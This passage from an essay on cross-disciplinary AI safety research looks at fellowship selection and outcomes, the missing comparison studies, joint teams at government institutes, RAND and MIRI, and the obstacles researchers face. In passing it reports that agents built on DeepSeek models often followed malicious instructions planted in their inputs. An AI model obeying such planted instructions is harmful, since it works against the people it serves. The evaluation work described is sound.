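People who meet in a fellowship may still write papers together after they leave. MATS, for example, holds seminars on both technical safety and governance. A researcher could test this by checking whether alumni from different tracks of the same cohort write together more often than alumni from different cohorts. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

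Horizon fellows take a new job but don't have to do a research project. An engineer in a congressional office learns how staff draft a bill, which objections lawyers raise and how long an agency takes to act on it. Afterwards the engineer may be able to do work that used to need two people. The immediate results are more likely to be briefings and legislation than papers.

### How MATS scores people from other fields

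A programme can welcome every background and still score outsiders lower. For its summer 2026 empirical track, MATS used the formula

score = 0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S,

where R is research skill, T is technical skill and S is soft skills. MATS multiplied R by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. The formula appears in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications*, one of a set of unsigned analyses of the programme's data.

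Suppose two applicants both score 8 for research skill, 7 for technical skill and 8 for soft skills, on a ten-point scale. The one with directly relevant experience gets an overall score of 7.65, while the one from a distant field gets 6.05. A perfect 10 for research skill would raise the second applicant's score only to 6.65.

That is a large penalty, but there is a reasonable case for it. Someone with no relevant experience may need most of a 12-week programme to learn the basics. A security specialist who applies to a security stream would count as a direct match, so the multiplier mainly affects people who want to leave their field, such as a hardware engineer who applies to study deception in language models. Italy's qualification panels also rated candidates lower for a poor fit, but MATS's mentors make the final choice and can prefer an unusual applicant who gets through the earlier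 stages.

### Where fellows went

About 60% of GovAI's fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other work, including other parts of AI safety. GovAI hosted 81 fellows in 2025, according to the main text of its annual report, although the director's introduction gives 74. Fellows who finished that year have taken jobs at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several think tanks.

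MATS reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It had earlier put the figure at about 80%, when the programme had supported 446 fellows. The fall could reflect a real change, a larger group of alumni or a different way of counting.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 in 2026, according to its *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*. More than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government jobs, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). In 2025 the institute gave a figure of 100%, but that included people who went on to graduate programmes.

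According to Anthropic, more than 80% of the fellows in its first cohort produced papers, and more than 40% later joined the company full-time. Past PIBBSS fellows have gone to organizations including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google.

Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and PIBBSS, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*. About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, and more than 10% had done another fellowship afterwards. Clay describes the 80% figure as "more directional than a conclusion".

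None of these figures measures cross-field work. A lawyer who takes a policy job and never speaks to an engineer counts as a success, and so does one who helps design a test for swapped models. The share of alumni who later completed a project with someone from another field would be more useful, but none of these programmes appears to publish it.

### Missing comparison groups

Fellows who do well might have done so without the fellowship. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, PIBBSS, Anthropic's fellowship and Horizon's, but not GovAI's. None had published a randomised trial, a follow-up of rejected applicants or results for a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

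One of the 17, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety who might have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's directors, said in reply to the audit that the funder Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times. The funder hasn't published those investigations, so outsiders can't check them.

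Selection is a serious problem for any simple comparison of fellows with other applicants. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Accepted applicants are likely to have better records, stronger references and more interest in the field than rejected ones. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to do this work.

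In a survey of MATS alumni that Kidd cites, 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines two quite different answers. Only 46% of alumni responded, according to Thomas-Walters, and those who felt they had benefited may have been more willing to answer.

MATS later surveyed its alumni on how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was improved research or technical skills (32 respondents), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). According to the accompanying analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. Still, the answers suggest that a fellowship can help someone change fields by giving them evidence that an employer in the new field will recognise.

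Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the fellowship. The programmes already keep application scores, and much of the information on later jobs and papers is public, but the programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use the old applications.

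Luck seems to affect selection enough for this to work. An analysis of selection at MATS (2026) found that information in the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Two applicants close to the cut-off may therefore be about equally good, even if one scored slightly higher.

The study is harder because the programmes are small. If 75% of fellows and 60% of near misses later worked in AI safety, a simple comparison would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, according to the standard sample-size formula. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026, so it would have to combine about three cohorts of that size or pool its data with other programmes.

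A study of whether fellowships lead to cross-field work would need many participants, because few alumni do such work. To detect a doubling in the share who publish a cross-field paper, from 5% to 10%, it would need about 430 people in each group. The result would apply only to applicants near the admission cut-off. The strongest fellows might gain less than those applicants because they had other good options, or more because they made better use of their mentors.

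Kidd argues that MATS exists mainly to speed up the careers of the strongest applicants, and that choosing slightly weaker fellows for the sake of an experiment could do harm if advanced AI is only a few years away. That is a reason not to assign places at random, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect anyone's chances.

Even if a programme is shown to affect careers, it might not increase the amount of work done, because a fellow may take a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this. Employers could provide some by saying whom they would have hired instead.

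### Four joint teams

A joint team can work without anyone who has mastered two fields, as long as its members can divide a problem and keep track of how the parts fit together.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and organises much of its research around particular risks, such as cyberattacks. Its machine-learning researchers work with specialists in those risks, and its policy staff can take the results to ministers. In 2024 its researchers and colleagues from GovAI published *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. Safety cases, which are common in industries such as nuclear power, are structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.

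The template shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It lists ways an attacker might use the model, then test tasks that represent them. The developer runs the tests and links the results to the claim. A security specialist can judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks, and a machine-learning researcher can judge whether the tests brought out the model's full ability. Policymakers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

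The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI systems. It works with other parts of the government, including defence and intelligence agencies, so some of the expertise comes from outside its own staff. Its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, followed from the government's AI Action Plan.

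CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on general ability, cost and security. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The security tests required knowledge of both model evaluation and attacks, while policy determined which models and risks to examine. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, so outside researchers would be wise to repeat the tests.

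RAND, a non-profit research organisation, usually forms a team for each project from staff with different training. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sets out five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest the most capable states. Security specialists could describe the attacks, but the team also had to understand how AI companies use the weights every day, because companies won't keep a defence that stops researchers from doing their jobs. The report's advice on which level to aim for is a policy judgement.

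The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, also has a small technical governance team. The team wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which covers the kind of check that the example paper proposes. To write it, the team had to consider how developers train models, how chips could record their use, how a country might cheat and what inspections rivals might accept. The team later drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

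The teams differ greatly in what they can examine. The British and American institutes can test some models before release, by agreement with the companies. RAND and MIRI rely more on interviews and public information, but don't need a company's permission to ask questions it may not welcome. A team trying to build the example paper's test would need both access to models before release and independence from the companies.

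All four publications combine fields, but they can't show how well the teams work. One successful report from each organisation may not be typical, and an author list doesn't show whether a lawyer changed an engineer's design or only checked the final draft. A fair comparison would give similar problems to joint teams and to separate specialists, and have outside experts judge the results. No such study seems to exist.

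### Objections and replies

A twelve-week fellowship is too short for a project like the example paper, which could easily take 18 months. A fellow may have only just learned the second field's vocabulary when the funding ends. In the study of research centres by Leahey and colleagues, repeated collaboration reduced the drawbacks of cross-field work, but a short post gives people little chance to work together repeatedly.

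Some programmes offer more time. MATS fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. With the longest extension, a fellow gets nearly 15 months in total. GovAI supported 15 people on one-year research posts in 2025 and lends staff to government bodies and the OECD. A residency connected to MATS is open to experienced researchers, including those from policy or governance, and encourages them to take risks.

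A fellow can also begin a project during a short programme and finish it later. The analysis of publications at MATS found that 26 of 42 fellows in one cohort had published something within about two years of taking part, compared with 12 of 87 in a cohort that had had only about six months. The cohorts may differ in other ways, but many papers probably appear long after the stipend ends. Somebody else must then pay for the remaining work, and a fellow with a new full-time job may never finish it.

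Another objection is that the results may earn no academic credit. A GovAI fellow may write a report, an opinion article or a blog post, and a university department that counts only papers at selected conferences would count none of these. An engineer who spends two years in a Horizon placement may return to the academic job market with no new papers.

For many fellows this hardly matters, because they don't want academic jobs. Horizon's alumni mostly stay in policy and government, where a good reference from a congressional office may help them more than a conference paper. A report can also influence practice without much academic recognition. Google DeepMind, for example, has used RAND's security levels in its safety framework.

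People who do want academic jobs can reduce the loss in some ways. They can turn a report into a paper, and both the incident framework and the paper on reporting flaws appeared at conferences. Anthropic's fellowship aims for a public result such as a paper submission. According to the La Follette School, Horizon's separate accelerator programme lets graduate students and professors do policy projects alongside their research. This protects an academic career better than leaving for two years, but it allows less time for policy work.

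Government and company teams may not be free to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help real attackers, and a company may give a government access to an unreleased model only if the findings stay confidential. Employers can also hold back results that embarrass them. Other researchers then can't check or build on the work.

Teams can sometimes publish their methods but keep sensitive results private. The UK institute has publicly released its testing software, and its safety case template can be useful without revealing how a particular model performed. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open models and public services, which removes one common reason for secrecy but also limits what they can study. For example, a fellow who wanted to test whether Anthropic's own servers run the model that passed its safety tests would need Anthropic's permission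 and access that the standard arrangement doesn't provide.

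## Whether incentives or other obstacles explain the gaps

Reviewers and hiring committees cannot remove some obstacles to cross-field work, such as a fellow's need for Anthropic's permission to test its servers. If such obstacles explain most of the missing work, changing how venues, funders and universities judge cross-field work would achieve little. The most direct evidence from AI safety is researchers' own accounts of what held them back from one kind of cross-field work.

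### What researchers say holds them back

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and field studies. A machine-learning researcher needs such methods to find out whether a warning changes what users do, but often has no training in them. Respondents rated how severely various factors had affected their ability to do this research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

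| Obstacle | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Preference to let other disciplines do it | 1.3 |
| Acceptance by usual publication venues | 1.0 |
| Impact on career | 0.93 |

At face value, these scores count against the incentive explanation. About 71% of respondents worked or studied at universities, so most had reason to care about publications. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than those who work on governance or study how people and AI affect each other. Yet they scored publication at 0.92 and careers at 0.83, both below average. If fear of reviewers kept them within their field, their scores would probably have been higher.

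However, a minority can feel the pressure strongly without it showing in an average. One interviewee's mentors opposed working with human subjects, and two others said their institutions or leaders didn't recognise the value of empirical methods. One of those two also struggled with the incompatible publication norms of theoretical AI and human-computer interaction. A fourth, whose adviser cared only about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. All four were students, although only seven of the 17 interviewees were students.

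Bo and colleagues break the scores down by discipline but not by seniority, so the overall average for careers could hide a substantial obstacle for students. For example, if the 27 students in the survey gave careers an average of 2.0 and the other 66 respondents gave 0.5, the overall average would be 0.94, almost exactly the reported figure.

The sample probably also leaves out many people whom incentives deterred. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 IASEAI conference, which attracts people from several fields, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. Someone who had given up cross-field work to protect their career would be less likely to attend. Respondents were also asked to answer the question only "if applicable", so those who had never considered human research could skip it. And human research already has its own conferences, so it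 is easier to publish than a paper that combines hardware security with European law.

Lack of time may itself result from incentives. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large human study and wanted to go back to benchmark work, which produces a good result within a few months. That colleague had time for research but could earn more credit by spending it on benchmarks. A future survey could ask what people would do with six extra months of paid research time. If most would write another paper in their own field, lack of time was not the main obstacle.

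Lack of funding is harder to dismiss as an obstacle. Another interviewee had a fully developed proposal for a study that would have cost about $300,000, but lost a major grant and couldn't run it. By one estimate in the interviews, a computational paper costs less than $1,000. More sympathetic reviewers wouldn't make up that difference in cost, but funders could.

### What each explanation predicts

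People may not know why they chose their topics, so studies can also look at what they do when an obstacle disappears. Researchers who don't need academic publications are the obvious group to study.

| Main obstacle | What researchers who don't need academic venues should do | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Academic incentives | Far more cross-field work than academics with similar skills and money | Academics cross fields more once their jobs are secure |
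| Time to learn a second field | Cross-field work only in teams that pool specialists | Cross-field work grows as learning gets cheaper |
| Lack of access | Cross-field work inside companies, and little elsewhere | Outsiders finish the parts that need no access |
| Secrecy | Solve the problems without publishing | Inspectors find working solutions inside companies |
| Lack of demand | Ignore the problems until someone asks | Work appears soon after a law or customer requires it |
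| No workable method | Try and fail | Papers multiply after the first success |
| None, because dividing the work is faster | Divide the problems too | The separate parts fit together |

The government institutes and non-profit teams that combine specialists produce cross-field work, as the incentive explanation predicts. But their employers removed several obstacles at once. The UK AI Security Institute has money, access and an audience in government, so its record is consistent with nearly every explanation for the gaps.

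The RAND and MIRI reports are more informative because they show that a good deal of cross-field work is possible without privileged access to companies' models. MIRI's draft treaty also suggests that researchers sometimes start work before it has a customer. But both teams had paid time, which Bo's respondents lacked most. Separating the effect of incentives from that of funding would require comparing these teams with academics who had the same money and time but still needed publications.

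None of these teams' publications combines a working test for swapped models with a legal definition of "the same model". So not depending on academic venues hasn't been enough for them to produce the example paper.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where research often needs expertise from outside machine learning. If academic incentives were the main obstacle, the companies' share should be clearly higher than the universities'.

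That comparison has limits. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they measured the papers' topics, not how many fields each paper combined. Companies also have their own incentives, including a reason not to publicise findings that could hurt sales.

### Access to companies' systems

Outsiders can't reproduce the most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

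Researchers therefore depend on the companies' goodwill for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to sending prompts and reading answers, with very little access to a model's internals, training data or source code. Exceptions include tests by the British and American government institutes and pilot projects with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that evaluate models.

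Companies have some understandable reasons to refuse wider access to their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that such access can leak trade secrets, and that an evaluator who works with several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Technical, legal and physical safeguards would reduce these risks, but companies may have few staff experienced enough to set them up, and those people are busy.

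Lack of access explains some of the gaps well, such as the shortage of investigations that need several companies' records. But in the data from Strauss and colleagues, company researchers, who can see user logs and incident reports, published no larger a share of papers on high-stakes uses than academics did. Either access alone doesn't lead researchers to do the work, or they do it and don't publish the results.

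### Work that companies keep private

A company that has found a good way to protect its model gains little by describing it and might help attackers. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang cites a review of attacks that copy models from users' devices. The reviewers knew of no defence in industry against several types of attack, but Zhang allows that companies may use defences they haven't published. Outsiders can find and publish attacks without the company's help. The literature can therefore include too few defences even when many are in use.

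Outside inspection could test this explanation. If the European Commission's inspectors found that large providers already keep signed records tying each answer to a tested model, it would mean that the technical problem is largely solved and that what's missing is publications. Inspectors' findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders may not learn the answer for years.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for gaps in work on problems that a company can't settle by itself. Its lawyers may have a detailed private view of when a model becomes "substantially modified", but regulators and competitors don't have to accept it. A check that the company runs privately also doesn't help a regulator who has reason to doubt the company's word.

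### Demand and workable methods

A researcher may reasonably avoid a difficult problem if nobody will use the answer. Until August 2026, the European Commission couldn't use its powers to inspect general-purpose models, so it had no immediate use for a method designed for those inspections. If lack of demand was the obstacle, papers that join law to technical checks should become much more common in 2027 and 2028, including at universities. Technical tests for swapped models were already becoming more common in 2025, which suggests that at least some researchers didn't wait. However, the EU had adopted the law granting those powers in 2024, so these researchers could have anticipated the demand.

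Demand doesn't always produce research. A policy manager at a non-profit organisation told Bo and colleagues that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". An organisation can want a study without funding it, although this manager's organisation does fund student fellowships for research with human participants.

There may also be demand for a research result but not for the product it leads to. Zhang considers the objection that AI security needs better ways to deploy existing defences more than it needs new ones. Many defences slow a system down, make it more expensive or require different hardware. Few companies would pay for expensive sealed hardware, for example, unless a regulator required it. More papers wouldn't remove that obstacle unless they made the method cheaper.

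It may be too early to solve some problems. Researchers have to understand how a system fails before they can protect it, and a premature defence can give people false confidence. Zhang accepts this explanation for new areas of AI security but doubts that it accounts for the shortage of defences across the whole field. If immaturity were the cause, the shortage should shrink as the field grows, yet the gap between attack and defence papers widened between 2017 and 2022. The gap appears to narrow after that, but this may not be real, because survey papers take time to cite recent work.

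The lack of a method was a serious obstacle for the example paper until Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype, and it is still an obstacle for the largest models.

These explanations account less well for the missing legal analysis. A lawyer can read the statutes without access to any company, and can propose a definition of "the same model" without new hardware. There is now a regulator who could use it. The shortage may be temporary, since California passed its law only in 2025 and law reviews publish slowly. If it lasts, the most likely reasons are that few lawyers understand the technology well enough, that nobody pays them to study it, or that their colleagues wouldn't value the result.

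### Learning a second field

Learning another field can take years, and even people who switch early in their careers seem to be at a disadvantage. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant was moving to a new subject. Applicants who made an average-sized move were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted than comparable applicants who stayed in their subject. The overall admission rate was 15%.

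Students who moved an average distance between fields and enrolled also had a 10.7% lower rate of graduation at any given time. They published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. The slower graduation is better evidence of a skills gap than the admissions result, because an admissions committee is a group of judges from one field. Applicants with a recommender from the new field appeared to face a much smaller admissions penalty, but the difference wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure.

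These disadvantages are moderate, and the study covers all subjects, not just AI safety. A student who moves from electrical engineering to computer science also has far less to learn than an engineer who needs to interpret a statute.

AI research tools could help test the skills explanation, because they should make a new field faster to learn. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI agents can explain an unfamiliar field, find the right papers and apply the field's standard measures, though they do less well where conventions are highly specialised or training data are scarce. If learning time was the main obstacle, cross-field work should have grown since these tools spread.

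There are signs that AI is helping scientists work outside their own fields. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, compared with about 29% if the earlier trend had continued. Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing also relied less on collaborators from other fields to broaden the range of subjects they worked on.

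Zheng and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the rise. The scientists who used AI most for writing had already worked across more fields before 2023, and the gap then widened. The sample includes only people with at least three papers between 2023 and 2025. This could inflate the number of fields they entered in those years, although the rise remained after the team controlled for output. The team also used 26 broad fields, so a move from medicine to immunology could count as much as one from medicine to engineering.

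Younger scientists' papers showed more signs of AI writing, but their references moved no further from their earlier work than before. Established scientists' references moved considerably further. If learning time were the only obstacle, the heaviest users of AI tools should have moved most. Zheng and colleagues suggest that funding, publication and promotion pressures give junior researchers stronger reasons to specialise. Established scientists also have more money and contacts, so this supports the incentive explanation only tentatively.

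Science as a whole may have changed less. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in structure, subject and vocabulary continued after 2022. The study didn't track whether individual scientists moved between fields, so more of them could be doing so without much effect on the average paper.

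In a small study, *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 interdisciplinary researchers access to ChatGPT and its Deep Research mode for one to two weeks in the summer of 2025. The tools helped them find papers and learn a second field's vocabulary. But participants found the answers hardest to check in the field they knew least, where they needed the most help. One who was new to virology admitted to being "not a good verifier of the area".

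Participants also had to make the connections between fields themselves. A chemist got useful links to biology only by writing prompts that stressed how molecules behave inside cells and animals. Models have improved greatly since then and should make fewer mistakes, but a newcomer to a field will still struggle to recognise the ones that remain. A security engineer could now get a plausible reading of the EU AI Act in minutes but would still need a lawyer to check it.

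Researchers who let AI choose their topics may do less cross-disciplinary work. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas stayed much closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work did. An agent that starts from papers on sealed hardware might therefore suggest a faster version but no work on the legal question.

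AI may also change how teams divide their work. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied statements of who did what on 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people shared each task, and each author took on a narrower range of tasks that overlapped less with those of co-authors. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together, which is true of many cross-field teams. This could make such teams faster, but it also gives members less reason to read each other's sections, such as an engineer reading a lawyer's.

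### When dividing a problem works

Specialists may be right to stay in their own fields. Nobody can master everything a complex problem requires, and a specialist will usually solve a well-defined part faster than someone still learning the basics. Bo and colleagues want more human research in AI safety, but they don't think every researcher should do it, and they accept that divisions between disciplines can be useful. The lack of joint papers may also matter little, because a regulator or company could combine the separate results.

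A rough calculation shows when dividing a problem among specialists is faster than working on it jointly. Suppose three specialists working in parallel each need four months for their part, while a joint team that confers throughout needs six months. If the separate parts fail to fit together with probability q, and the specialists then have to start again, their expected time is 4 / (1 − q) months. Dividing the problem is faster as long as q is below one third. The expected time is about 4.4 months at q = 0.1 and eight months at q = 0.5.

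The calculation assumes that somebody notices when the parts don't fit. Somebody usually does in a company that has to ship a product, but when the parts are separate papers, checking that they fit may be nobody's job, so work with mismatched parts can look finished for years.

Bo and colleagues point out that research on explainable AI had this problem. Technical researchers developed ways to explain a model's decisions. They assumed that explanations would help people work with AI, but had no means of checking this. When others tested the assumption on people, they found that explanations can make users rely too much on a model and make worse decisions.

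Dividing a problem among specialists doesn't seem to be enough. Organisations that don't need academic publications do divide the work, but they often make someone responsible for how the parts fit together instead of just commissioning separate reports. The UK institute's safety case template, for instance, ties the specialists' work to a single claim about risk.

Dividing the work works best when the fields can agree at the start on what each part must deliver, as with the questions the UK institute's Alignment Project sets for single fields. The example paper is harder to divide because its authors can't fix the definition of "the same model" in advance. The lawyer's definition determines which changes the test has to detect, but the test's sensitivity limits which definitions a regulator can enforce. If the lawyer decides that adding a content filter makes a new model, and the engineer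 finds that the test can't detect the filter, they have to change the definition or the test.
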